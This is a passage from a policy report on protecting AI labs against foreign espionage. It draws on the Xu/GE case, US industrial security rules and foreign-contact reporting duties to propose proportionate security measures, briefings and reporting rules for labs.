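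Xu's requests went from a talk to the contents of a work laptop in less than a year. Those made after November 2017 show what Xu wanted, but not what Zheng would have handed over without the FBI's involvement. Xu was also responding to Zheng, who had followed the FBI's instructions to express interest in another exchange.

Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he arrived to meet Zheng. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and blank memory cards, and officers also found photographs of Zheng and his family. He became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret offences in November 2021, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The judge estimated the intended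 loss to GE at about $50 million, even assuming that a Chinese rival would take only 1% of GE's business for one year.

The appeal court upheld the sentence in July 2024, but Xu served only a fraction of it. President Biden granted him clemency that November, less than seven years after his arrest, in a deal to free three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

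GE had many ordinary protections. Hull lists confidentiality agreements, recurrent training, and access limited to those who needed it. But GE could do little about an invitation it hadn't heard of. If Zheng had mentioned it in March 2017, someone could have checked the host, gone through the slides and told him to refuse the money.

### Approaches through networking sites

Chen used a real university's name, but other approaches come from companies that may exist only on a website. In April 2025 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the US government's counterintelligence office, warned that Chinese intelligence was targeting current and former federal employees. Nextgov's *China is trying to recruit current and former feds, intelligence document warns* (2025) reports that operatives posed as consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks on social and professional networking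 sites. The warning came during mass layoffs, when many recipients would have been looking for work.

Officials have since described the same tactic elsewhere. An official interviewed for the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Foreign intel job scams target current, former DOD employees* called such offers "intelligence operations in disguise". *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application* (Ouellette, 2026) describes a DCSA warning from early 2026 that foreign services increasingly approach defence contractors' staff through hiring, recruiting and professional outreach. These warnings from security agencies don't show how often the approaches succeed.

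An AI researcher might be offered a few hundred dollars for an hour's call about trends in model training. Legitimate firms also pay specialists for calls with investors, so the fee alone doesn't prove bad intent. The offer is more suspicious if the caller won't name the client or keeps steering the conversation from the field in general to the researcher's employer. The Center for Development of Security Excellence also lists as a warning sign any assurance that the researcher needn't worry about security, since an honest client would have little reason to give one.

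### An invented conversation at a poster session

Machine learning researchers have many reasons to be open. At a poster session, authors stand beside their work for hours and answer anyone's questions, and those who explain it well attract collaborators and job offers. Researchers are less guarded at dinners afterwards. A job candidate has to show what she contributed to projects that her current employer may not have published, and her interviewers may work for a competitor.

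Suppose a lab has published a test of whether models admit that they don't know an answer. Its newest model does far better on the test than the previous one, but the lab hasn't disclosed how it trained the model to do so. At a conference, a visitor to the lab's poster praises the test and asks the researcher presenting it how she chose the questions. The paper explains this, and she is happy to go through it.

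He then says the lab must have spent a fortune on people to label what the model knows. She replies that they hardly used any. He confides that his own group tried using a stronger model as a judge and gave up, and she says the model's own answers were more useful than any judge. He remarks, as if everyone knew it, that labs do this sort of training last. She tells him it worked better before the training on human preferences. Finally, he guesses it took millions of examples, and she says tens of thousands.

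Each of these answers would look minor on its own, but together they let someone who knows the field work out a likely method, in which the lab asks the model the same question several times, treats disagreement among its answers as a sign that it lacks the information, and rewards "I don't know" as a response. The visitor has also learned when to do this and roughly how much data to use.

For example, a rival team might be choosing between three sources of feedback (people, a judge model or the model's own answers), two points in training and three dataset sizes, which gives 18 combinations. If only one works and each takes two weeks to test, the team would need 9.5 attempts on average, or 19 weeks. If it learns the right combination in a conversation, it needs only one attempt, or two weeks.

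A prepared speaker would stop at the remark about labelling, because there the conversation moves from the published test to unpublished training. She could say that the lab hasn't published its training method and return to the test. She would need to give the same answer to every guess about training, because if she corrected the wrong guesses and refused to comment on the right ones, he could tell which were right.

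The visitor is much more likely to be a student or an engineer from another company than a spy, but she doesn't have to decide which he is, because the same reply works for all of them.

### Which defences are likely to help

The poster example depends on the speaker knowing in advance where to stop. For each paper or talk, a lab could give its speakers a half-page list of what they may discuss freely and what they should leave out. A lab that reviews papers before publication could agree the list during that review. The list should describe restricted subjects broadly, for example "how we trained this model", because a detailed list of secrets would be worth stealing. The experiments above didn't test such lists, but the reasoning behind them is strong, because a speaker with a list no longer has to judge each answer while someone is trying to influence her. A list also tells cautious staff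 what they are free to talk about.

CREST cites a finding that information campaigns warning employees about telephone scams still worked after one week but not after two. If warnings about elicitation wear off as quickly, annual training would do almost nothing to protect staff at a conference six months later. A lab would do better to give a 15-minute briefing in the few days before each trip.

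Knowing about the Scharff technique may not be enough to resist it. In an experiment with 120 people playing sources, researchers told half of them to think carefully about what the interviewer already knew and to offer only that. The advice made no real difference. Those who received it gave an average of 1.62 pieces of information the interviewer already had, compared with 1.65 for the others. This suggests that briefings should set fixed limits on which subjects people discuss, rather than ask them to work out what a stranger knows.

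The Center for Development of Security Excellence lists several warning signs: all-expenses-paid invitations to lecture abroad, requests for a summary of a talk 6 to 12 months ahead, detailed technical questions, and people who keep returning to the same booth. Innocent academics do all of these things. A lab could reasonably ask staff to mention a paid invitation before accepting it, but shouldn't treat a persistent questioner as a suspect. Davis notes that Xu generally targeted people with connections to China. Briefings should therefore explain that staff can be approached during a family visit, without making the visit seem suspicious.

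Paying for staff travel to approved talks is a cheap protection. If staff also decline speaking fees, a host has less opportunity to make them feel obliged. Paying also gives the lab a reason to learn about the invitation.

Rehearsed replies can help, though some official suggestions suit scientists badly. The center advises changing the subject, pointing to public websites, deflecting the question, answering vaguely or feigning ignorance. An author who pretends not to understand her own poster will look foolish or dishonest. "We haven't published that" is easier to say and harder to argue with. Researchers may benefit most from rehearsing how to leave a mistake uncorrected, since this goes against their habits.

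A debrief after a trip should take about ten minutes and cover which unpublished subjects came up, what strangers already seemed to know, and who wants to stay in touch. Asking only whether someone revealed anything isn't enough, because the Scharff experiments suggest that people are poor judges of this. Colleagues who attended the same event should compare notes, since a collector may have asked each of them for a different piece of information. Any formal duty to report foreign contacts is separate.

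Travel devices protect files, but they don't stop people from revealing information in conversation. According to the Justice Department, Xu worked with colleagues to hack or copy computers in hotel rooms while their owners were at dinner with intelligence officers. A laptop that holds only the talk, with no saved passwords or route into the lab's systems, would give them little. Issuing such laptops only for trips to China would not have covered the last stage of the Xu case, when Xu asked Zheng to bring his work computer to Europe.

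### The cost to ordinary scientific exchange

These precautions take little time. If each trip requires 20 minutes to agree a list, 15 minutes for a briefing and 10 minutes for a debrief, the total is 45 minutes, or under 2% of a 40-hour conference. A lab with 200 researchers who each attend two conferences a year would spend 300 hours a year on this, or an hour and a half per researcher.

It is harder to estimate how much conversation is lost to a list of restricted subjects. If a researcher has 40 substantial conversations at a conference and five reach a restricted subject, the list cuts short one in eight. The lab learns less from those five, because people at conferences share more with colleagues who share in return. The loss will be larger for someone whose work is mostly unpublished and close to zero for someone presenting a public safety test. Broad lists increase the loss, so a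 lab should remove subjects once it has published them or once others have found the same thing.

Copying defence contractors' rules in full would greatly restrict AI researchers' exchanges with outsiders. The Center for Development of Security Excellence tells staff not to respond in any way to a request from someone they can't verify. AI researchers who followed this rule would have to ignore students abroad who write with questions about published papers. Even US counterintelligence officials, in NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), call international collaboration "a cornerstone of academic excellence". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve restrictions on researchers' travel and communication for the two highest security levels, where they expect security measures to change how the whole organisation works.

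## How defence contractors organise security against spying

The same recruiters and intelligence collectors target defence contractors. US contractors that handle classified information all follow the rules of the National Industrial Security Program, which the US government created by executive order in 1993 to replace separate programmes at various agencies. The rules are set out in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

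DCSA runs the programme for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies. It covers 90% to 95% of US classified contracts and more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

### Who decides what is secret

Only a government official with written authority can classify information in the first place. The official chooses one of three levels (confidential, secret or top secret) according to how much a leak could harm national security. The agency that awards a contract tells the company in writing which elements of the work to protect. When employees reuse classified material in a new document, they carry over the original markings.

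A company that thinks an agency has classified something wrongly can challenge the decision, and the government may not penalise it for doing so. If the company hears nothing within 120 days, it can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies.

Most of what a company invents for itself can't be classified. According to the eCFR, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. An AI lab that trains a model with its own money therefore can't get the weights classified under these rules, however much damage a theft would do. A model built for a government agency could qualify. As an exception, the Department of Energy can classify some privately generated nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act.

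### Clearing a company and its staff

A company can't apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for particular work that requires classified information. The company must be organised under US law, operate from the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. A lab that won a classified contract could join the programme this way, but the rules would protect the government's information, not the lab's own research.

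The government also decides which employees are eligible for access. An eligible employee can see specific information only if they need it and have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Companies may request clearances only for as many people as the work requires, and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff.

Each company appoints three officials, who need clearances and, except in unusual cases, US citizenship. The senior management official is accountable for the whole operation and can't delegate that accountability. The facility security officer directs the security measures, and the insider-threat official runs the insider-threat programme. One person may hold several of these posts, which can cause problems in small firms. A DCSA employee told GAO about a company owner who was also the security officer and said he had no time for security because he was an engineer.

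A contractor must safeguard classified material, train its staff, report specified events and let government investigators interview employees and read personnel files. It must also inspect itself at least once a year. The senior management official then certifies in writing that the inspection took place and that the company has taken corrective action. The contractor must apply a graduated scale of penalties to employees who break the rules, and keep track of them to spot patterns of carelessness.

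Employees get a briefing on foreign intelligence threats, how adversaries recruit insiders, computer security and what to report before they first see classified information. They repeat the training every 12 months and get a debriefing when they leave or lose access. Contractor staff completed 338,136 courses in the 2025 fiscal year, according to GAO, though that figure doesn't show whether the training changed anyone's behaviour.

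### From an odd email to the FBI

Suppose a radar engineer at a cleared contractor gets an email from a consultancy she has never heard of, offering her $400 for an hour's call about industry trends. When she asks what the client wants to know, the sender mentions the range of a system her team is building.

A cleared employee who receives a suspicious message tells the facility security officer. She doesn't have to show that the sender is a spy, because contractors must report any attempt to elicit information from a cleared employee, whatever the person's nationality. They must also report any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting her.

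The insider-threat official can check whether anyone else has had the same offer. If a colleague accepted the fee, told nobody and has since copied files unrelated to his work, the company would have to report him too. It must report adverse information about any cleared employee, even one who has left, but it must not report rumours. The courts have held that he can't successfully sue the company for defamation if it reports what the rules require.

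Both reports go to the DCSA official responsible for the facility. Counterintelligence staff can compare the email with reports from other contractors, which the company cannot do alone. If the facts suggest actual, probable or possible espionage, the company must also write promptly to the nearest FBI field office, without waiting for DCSA to decide whether the FBI should know, and send DCSA a copy. The unsolicited email might not meet that test, but the colleague's conduct probably would.

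Most reports are not judged credible or serious. A DCSA official quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* said the agency receives about 30,000 reports a year, of which 4,000 or 5,000 are credible. DVIDS, a US military media service, gives a total of more than 32,000 for one year, with 3,000 to 4,000 considered serious. These shares range from about 9% to 17%. A lab that set up a similar channel should expect many false alarms and shouldn't blame the people who raise them.

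DCSA also publishes an annual report for contractors on the technologies foreign collectors most often target and the methods they favour. Its reviewers discuss with each facility how someone might approach its staff.

### Foreign owners and investors

A foreign government that can influence a company doesn't need to recruit one of its engineers. Under the programme, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. Companies disclose foreign ties on a standard form, and they must tell the government when they begin negotiating their sale to a foreign buyer.

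The remedy depends on how much power the investor has. The main arrangements described by eCFR are:

| Foreign investor's position | Usual arrangement | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board identifies the investor and certifies that it will have no access to classified information |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
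| Owns or controls the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority of board seats, and the company may need a special government decision before it sees the most sensitive categories of information |
| Owns the company but gives up its votes | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens approved by the government vote in the owner's place |

All except the board resolution require a permanent security committee of the board and a technology control plan, which sets out how the company will keep foreign staff and visitors away from information they aren't authorised to see. The company also has to separate its networks from the foreign owner's. Foreign loans and income can raise the same concerns as foreign shareholdings, so the government may ask a company to change a loan agreement or find other customers.

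Congress has extended these checks beyond classified work. A 2019 law requires the Defense Department to assess foreign influence over contractors whose contracts exceed $5 million, but it generally exempts commercial products and services. An AI lab might face such an assessment if it built a custom system for the military, but probably wouldn't if it sold the military ordinary subscriptions.

Labs can copy part of this voluntarily. A lab could list its foreign investors and lenders, check which answer to a government, and deny those that do technical briefings and seats on any board committee that handles security. This addresses the route Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call organisational leverage, without restricting researchers. The hard part is turning down money from an investor who insists on access.

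### Reviews and ratings

DCSA is supposed to review a facility every 12 months if it holds classified material or has a foreign-ownership arrangement, and every 18 months otherwise. It can adjust this schedule according to risk. One official can review a small facility in a day, but larger sites need a team that includes computer specialists.

The review ends in one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. In DCSA's *Intro to the Security Rating Score*, a facility that broadly complies starts at 100 points and needs 131 for a commendable rating or 151 for a superior one. An unsatisfactory rating leads to another review within 30 days, and a marginal rating leads to one within 120 days.

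DCSA can also invalidate a company's clearance, which stops it from winning new classified contracts until it fixes the problem. If the company can't or won't fix it, DCSA can revoke the clearance.

According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, 99% of facilities are in "general conformity" with the rules and so receive at least a satisfactory rating. General conformity means that reviewers found no critical or systemic weakness and no serious security issue. The high pass rate may reflect good compliance, but it also means that a pass can't distinguish a company that would notice a recruited employee from one that merely has its paperwork in order.

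In 2025 GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 DCSA staff, and participants in six groups said that many insider-threat programmes didn't work well in practice. One recalled asking a five-person company about its programme and being told, "we look at each other and that's it". Participants in six groups also linked poor self-inspections to security problems, and some accused companies of just ticking the boxes.

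### How well the programme performs

DCSA (2026) published the most recent threat figures in January. Résumés sent to cleared companies made up 28% of reported attempts to obtain technology, the largest share of any method. Approaches to experts, such as paid consultations, made up 21%, and the use of business relationships 16%. East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 43% of reported incidents.

These are shares of what companies noticed and reported, so they are weak evidence of which methods succeed. A personnel department can easily forward a suspicious résumé, but a spy who befriends an employee may never appear in the figures. The number of reports has also grown, from nearly 24,000 in the 2021 fiscal year, according to HSToday, to the more than 32,000 mentioned above. This may be because foreign services became more active or because contractors became better at reporting.

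DCSA has struggled to carry out its reviews. In the 2023 fiscal year, 9,611 facilities were due for one and the agency completed 3,618, or about 38%. It completed 4,634 in 2025, which would still be less than half if a similar number were due. GAO noted in an earlier audit that about 60% of cleared facilities went without a review in the 2016 fiscal year.

Delays in security reviews appear to make security worse. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late. The agency had 329 industrial security staff in the field in 2025, or one for about every 38 facilities. In 2023 it asked for 436 more people across four types of job, but the Pentagon had not adopted the proposal as of September 2025. The agency has an interest in stressing the danger because it wants more staff, but the number of missed reviews supports its case.

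To save time, DCSA assigned about 5,000 facilities that hold no classified material to a centre that works remotely. All 12 focus groups criticised the centre, mainly for having too few staff, and participants in eight groups said on-site visits were critical for finding problems. A lab that hires outside security reviewers should therefore let them visit in person.

GAO counted 815 security violations that were open at some point in the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly 60% were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified computer system, and 11.5% involved improper storage, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (2026). Contractors reported most of the violations themselves. Spills can happen through carelessness, and the total doesn't measure how many secrets reached a foreign government.

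DCSA also had 1,032 vulnerabilities on record that companies had not yet fixed. Even contractors with decades of practice find it hard to get people to follow procedures. Training, decisions about who gets access, and reporting accounted for 503 of the vulnerabilities (49%), compared with 111 (11%) for information system security.

Trusted staff still steal from defence contractors. Peter Williams, for example, sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. The sale reflects badly on the contractor that employed him, but it isn't necessarily a failure of this programme, which protects only classified information. Nobody can say how many thefts the programme has prevented, because no comparable contractors handle classified work without it.

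DCSA spent $163.2 million on industrial security in the 2025 fiscal year. FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reports that contractors spent about $1.5 billion on protecting classified information in 2017, on top of the government's $18.3 billion. The contractors' spending would average $120,000 per facility across 12,500 facilities, though large sites that store classified material must spend far more than small offices that hold none.

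### What an AI lab could copy

A contractor knows what it must protect because the government tells it. A lab would have to write its own list, which is simple for weights and much harder for research ideas. The lab could authorise a few senior people to declare something secret, and require them to record the reason and an expiry date. Researchers should be able to challenge a decision and get an answer within days, because some insights would stop being useful before a 120-day wait ended.

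Labs can easily appoint the same three officials as contractors and have an executive sign off on an annual self-inspection, but contractors' experience suggests this achieves little if nobody checks the result. An outside reviewer could ask for records of the last five warning signs staff reported and what the lab did about each. These records would be harder to fake than a written policy.

A private company can't reproduce the legal authority behind the programme. Within the limits of employment and privacy law, it can use employment contracts to require staff to accept checks and reporting duties, but it can't search government records or compel outsiders to answer questions. It also can't make the FBI open a case, but anyone can report suspected espionage, so a lab should at least know whom to call at its local field office.

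Labs could share some threat intelligence by pooling descriptions of suspicious approaches, such as strange consulting offers, including the names of front companies and the questions asked. One lab can infer little from a single offer, but five labs that received the same offer in a month could recognise a pattern by comparing reports. Labs should be much more careful about sharing the names of their own employees, since they lack the protection from defamation claims that contractors have for required reports. Sharing names informally could also put an innocent researcher on an industry blacklist.

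Sanctions are the hardest part of the system for a lab to copy. DCSA can cut a contractor off from new classified work, and an employee who loses eligibility loses access to classified work at other contractors too. A lab can discipline or dismiss someone, but it has little reason to punish itself for weak security. Its board could tie part of executives' pay to an outside security review, or large customers could write security conditions into their contracts. Either would give managers a reason to fix problems, though a board or customer can waive its own conditions when a deadline is close.

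Smaller organisations may be able to share the cost. The *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026) from ISOO, the government office that oversees the programme's policy, describes a pilot in which small contractors and universities can do secret and top-secret work on a service provider's systems without building their own cleared facilities. AI labs could fund something similar so that outside safety researchers can study sensitive models without each group building a secure site.

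## Reporting foreign contacts and travel

A contractor can warn the government about a suspicious approach only if the employee involved tells someone. US rules therefore require people with clearances to report certain contacts, trips and changes in their own lives. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists these in *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), which covers both government employees and contractors. Section 117.8 of the industrial security rules (eCFR, *Reporting requirements*) makes the directive binding on contractors and their cleared staff.

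### What cleared staff must report

The directive treats anyone who isn't a US citizen or US national as a foreign national, which includes a neighbour who has held a green card for 20 years. Its main duties are:

| Event | Who must report it | Deadline | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal travel abroad | Everyone with a clearance | Before the trip; changes of itinerary within five business days of return | US territories; unplanned day trips to Canada or Mexico can wait until five business days after return |
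| Unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service | Everyone with a clearance | As soon as possible | None |
| A continuing close relationship with a foreign national | Everyone with a clearance | As soon as possible, then only after a significant change | Limited or casual public contact |
| An attempt to get protected information by elicitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement | Everyone with a clearance | As soon as possible | None |
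| Applying for foreign citizenship or a foreign passport | Everyone with a clearance | Beforehand, or as soon as possible | None |
| Sharing a home with a foreign national for more than 30 days | Top-secret holders | As soon as possible | Shorter stays |
| Foreign bank accounts, property or business interests | Top-secret holders | Beforehand, or as soon as possible | None |

A relationship counts as close if it involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, however the two people met or keep in touch. The directive also covers any contact that involves an "exchange of personal information". ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) criticised this phrase as broad and undefined. Read literally, it would cover giving a phone number to a foreign parent at the school gate.

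DCSA narrowed the phrase "exchange of personal information" for contractors in 2021. Jones explains in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3* that an exchange now counts only if the employee knows the other person's name and nationality, shares something she wouldn't make public, and expects further contact. Contact solely through work doesn't count unless affection or obligation develops. The State Department dropped the exchange of personal information as a trigger, so two people with identical friendships can have different reporting duties depending on which agency's rules cover them.

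Other agencies are stricter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires clearance holders to give notice of personal travel at least five days before departure and to report most other events within five days, according to the NRC's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders*. They must also report having a parent, sibling, spouse or child in a country whose interests may be adverse to those of the United States.

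Cleared staff must also report some conduct by cleared colleagues. The directive lists refusal to follow security rules, unexplained wealth, heavy debt, alcohol abuse, illegal drug use, crime and misuse of government computers. It also lists apparent mental health problems that could affect someone's ability to protect secrets, and any activity that raises doubts about a colleague's eligibility. People who don't report can lose their clearances. The U.S. Army's *Army Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* applies this penalty to soldiers and civilians who don't report a coworker.

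### One trip, from itinerary to debrief

Suppose an engineer at a cleared contractor plans to spend ten days with her aunt in Chengdu. Under DCSA's *SEAD 3 Job Aid* (2022), she gives the facility security officer her itinerary, her passport details, the names of any foreign travelling companions and an emergency contact. She also lists the foreign citizens, companies and officials she expects to meet, and why.

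The security officer enters the trip in a government database. Because China appears in the US intelligence community's threat assessment, he arranges a briefing with a DCSA counterintelligence agent. He then checks for a State Department travel advisory and passes on its contents. The directive lets agencies refuse permission for personal travel, but DCSA's checklist for contractors has no approval step.

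During the visit, a family friend introduces the engineer to a man from a local institute. He asks for her contact details and asks which radar her team is working on. When she gets home, she reports the unplanned meeting, including the man's name, how he contacted her and what he asked. The security officer adds her report to the database and contacts the counterintelligence agent, who may debrief her.

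DCSA can compare the man's name, email address and questions with reports from other companies. Investigators can also compare the engineer's reports with what she writes on her next security questionnaire. Most likely nothing more will happen, or she will get advice on how to respond if he writes again. If other engineers have met the same man, the FBI may want to talk to her. If she has hidden earlier meetings with him, the government may review her clearance.

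Reporting creates a lot of paperwork. DoD delayed travel reporting for contractors until August 2022 while DCSA built a tool for submitting trips in bulk. According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, companies that use the tool must submit trips at least every 30 days. Some reports may therefore reach the government after the traveller has come home.

### What the reports are for

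One purpose of reporting is to find patterns across people, because an employee who gets an odd request can't see who else has received one like it. In one year, the agency that preceded DCSA received 34,213 suspicious-contact reports and identified 989 possible collectors for investigation, or about one for every 35 reports, according to FedScoop's *Counterintelligence programs a new trend for private defense firms*. These were leads, so the figure doesn't show how many were spies or how many operations the reports stopped.

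Reporting also protects the employee who is approached. A recruiter can't threaten to expose a relationship or a small favour that the employer already knows about. The employee gets advice before she owes anyone anything, and the report counts in her favour if investigators later question the relationship. Jones notes that the government's criteria for granting security clearances give credit for promptly reporting contacts, requests and threats.

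A reporting duty also lets an employer act against an employee who knew he had to report a foreign business contact and didn't, without proving that he passed on any secrets. Where there is no such duty, an employee who never mentions the contact has done nothing wrong, and his silence reveals little.

The government can apply reporting requirements strictly, as a Defense Department appeal board did in a September 2024 decision. In 2018, a contractor's employee had told his employer in California about his relationship with a foreign woman, and he ended it that December on an FBI agent's recommendation. He later flew across the country to see her and resumed the relationship, but didn't tell his new employer in Virginia. The board upheld the denial of his clearance, ruling that neither his reports to the first company nor his contact with the FBI satisfied his duty to report to the second.

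The board had a reasonable basis for its decision, because the new employer couldn't manage a risk it didn't know about. But other employees may notice that a man who had reported the relationship at the start still lost his clearance. A lab that wants people to report early should make it easy to correct an incomplete report.

### What is known about compliance

A colleague's report helped catch Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel. His supervisor already distrusted him, but suspected a security problem only after a coworker reported seeing him take a package of top-secret material out of the building. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a member of a Navy spy ring, saw him copy a sensitive communications line without permission and knew he took classified papers home. They didn't report him because they assumed he was catching up on work.

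*Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003) draws on interviews with security and management staff from 20 government agencies and on focus groups with supervisors and employees. Managers said most reports came from people reporting on themselves, with few from supervisors and even fewer from coworkers. Participants feared harming their colleagues or suffering repercussions themselves. They were willing to report an obvious security threat, but unsure what to do about debts, drinking and other personal problems.

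The best figures on under-reporting come from *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), a later study by the same Defense Department research office. It checked whether serious events recorded in other government databases had matching reports in the department's security records. There was no matching report for 66% to 73% of criminal investigations, 86% to 93% of arrests, and 91% to 98% of positive drug tests.

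These figures don't show that individuals hid the events. A commander may have known about an arrest but not passed it on, or a security manager may have failed to enter it. The ranges also depend partly on how closely the researchers required the dates of the report and the event to match. Still, if security reporting misses most arrests even though they leave official records, a lab shouldn't assume that staff will report private conversations. Foreign friendships leave no comparable record, so the study couldn't measure how many go unreported.

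Clearer rules might help with the uncertainty that Wood and Marshall-Mies found. A guide described on ODNI's *Personnel Security* page lists only serious behaviours that require little or no speculation, because people who have to make a judgement call often report nothing. Clearer rules won't remove the fear of punishment, which can grow after a missed deadline. ClearanceJobs advises people who have taken an unreported trip to report it anyway, but someone who expects to lose her job for reporting late has reason to ignore that advice.

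### Reports at a 3,000-person lab

An AI lab that copied the broadest version of the directive would collect a huge number of reports about ordinary friendships. The following calculation compares a rule that covers every continuing foreign relationship with one that covers only specific events. It rests on these assumptions:

- The lab has 3,000 employees, of whom 1,200 (40%) were born abroad.
- Each foreign-born employee has 25 continuing personal relationships with people who aren't US citizens or nationals, and each US-born employee has four. Contacts that exist only through work don't count.
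- Employees report all these relationships in the first year. In each later year, they report a fifth as many, either because a relationship is new or because it has changed significantly.
- For every 1,000 employees, there are 50 reportable requests for non-public information each year, 100 offers of money or paid travel, 10 unofficial contacts with foreign officials, and one case of pressure on relatives. These rates are the same for foreign-born and US-born staff.
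- Everyone complies, each event produces one report, and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each report.

The broad rule would produce 1,200 × 25 + 1,800 × 4 = 37,200 reports in its first year, and the narrow rule would produce 150 + 300 + 30 + 3 = 483.

| | Every foreign relationship | Defined triggers only |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the first year | 37,200 | 483 |
| Reports in each later year | 7,440 | 483 |
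| Review time in a later year | 2,480 hours | 161 hours |
| Later annual reports per foreign-born employee | 5 | 0.16 |
| Later annual reports per US-born employee | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Foreign-born staff, 40% of the workforce, would file 81% of the reports under the broad rule. Requiring staff to report personal travel would add another 2,700 reports a year if foreign-born staff averaged 1.5 trips abroad annually and US-born staff averaged 0.5.

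The numbers are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend on exact values. Halving the relationships and doubling the triggers would still leave 3,720 reports against 966. DCSA's figures suggest that the trigger rates may be too high. The agency receives more than 32,000 suspicious-contact reports a year from an industry with over a million cleared employees, or about 32 per 1,000, compared with 161 per 1,000 in this calculation. The comparison is rough, because companies also report suspicious résumés and network activity, and AI researchers may get more consulting offers than defence workers.

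Suppose foreign services approach five of the lab's employees each year and each approach produces one report. Reviewers would have to find those five among 7,440 reports under the broad rule (one in 1,488), but among 483 under the narrow rule (about one in 97). The narrow rule would also give them much more time for each report.

The broad rule's one advantage is that it could record a friendship with a recruiter months before he asked for anything, whereas a trigger rule would miss him until his first request or offer. But a report from that early stage would look like thousands of innocent ones. A lab might consider broader reporting for a few people with full access to its weights, since 50 employees with the same mix of backgrounds would file only 124 reports each year after the first. It would need to base that duty on their access and apply it to all of them.

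### A rule a lab could run

A workable rule would ask staff to report what somebody did, not whom they know. The same four triggers would apply to every employee, and to approaches from people of any nationality:

- Someone presses for non-public information after a refusal, or asks for it privately while hiding who they are or whom they represent.
- Someone outside the lab offers money, a valuable gift or paid travel in return for a talk or advice connected with the employee's work.
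- A foreign official contacts the employee outside normal duties and shows an interest in the lab. Renewing a passport at a consulate doesn't count unless the official asks about work.
- Someone pressures or threatens the employee or a relative to get information or influence.

These definitions leave out ordinary job offers and most questions at a poster session, which a conference debrief can cover. The lab could also exempt hosts it has already checked, such as major conferences that routinely pay for speakers' travel. Without such exemptions, staff would soon treat the rule as a formality.

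Contractors must already report elicitation regardless of the nationality of the person asking. This makes sense for security because a foreign service can use an American consultant as its intermediary. Applying the same rule to everyone also spares employees from having to account for their parents and friends, although discrimination law raises wider questions about how labs treat foreign staff.

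The report can be short. It should cover who made contact, when and how, what they wanted and offered, and how the employee replied. The lab shouldn't ask employees to include their citizenship or a list of relatives. It could ask for reports within five working days, while stating that it will always accept late ones.

The promise to protect people who report early should also cover people who report late, and it should protect against penalties less obvious than dismissal. An employee who reports a threat against her brother and is then taken off her project will feel punished, whatever the lab calls the decision. The fear of being punished may be greater for someone on a work visa, who could have to leave the country if she lost her job. The lab could tell its staff each year how many people reported an approach and how many faced any consequence. If it removes someone's access to protect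 them, it should explain why, set a date to review the decision and protect their pay and promotion prospects.

Reports should go to a small security team that answers to the general counsel or a board committee. Line managers shouldn't see the reports, because managers decide on pay and promotion, but the team could tell a manager the minimum needed to protect a project. Before contacting the FBI about threats to an employee's relatives abroad, the team should normally consult the employee, who may know better than the lab what could put those relatives in danger.

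A lab could delete the employee's name from routine reports after two years and keep details of the approach, such as a front company's name or email address, longer. Two years would have covered the Xu case, which lasted 13 months from first message to arrest. A shorter limit would protect privacy better but make slow operations harder to spot. The lab would have to keep reports that are part of an open investigation or legal dispute.

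The duty to report colleagues should be much narrower than the directive's. A lab could limit it to conduct such as copying restricted files without a work reason, asking for someone else's password or removing protected hardware. It should leave debt, drinking and mental health to voluntary support services. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and require scholars with clearances to report, take a broader view. Their *OSEC Frequently Asked Questions* answers the objection that reporting colleagues is "snitching" by noting that worrying behaviour often comes from stress or ignorance of the rules, so reporting it can get a colleague help. That argument is more persuasive if the report does lead to help.

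The directive also requires cleared staff to report any journalist who seeks classified information from them, even if the staff reveal nothing. A lab that copied this rule could learn who was talking to the press about safety problems. Its own rule should therefore exempt contact with journalists, regulators and lawyers. Ordinary confidentiality duties would still apply, within the limits of whistleblower law.

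### What California law allows

Defence contractors can cite federal rules when they ask about employees' private lives, and their staff chose to apply for clearances. An AI lab can usually rely only on its employment contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, where the law limits those contracts in several ways.

California's constitution protects privacy against private employers as well as the government. Courts consider how serious an intrusion is and whether the employer's reason justifies it. A lab can easily explain why it wants to know about a stranger who offers money for its research, but it would find it much harder to justify a register of every employee's foreign friends and partners.

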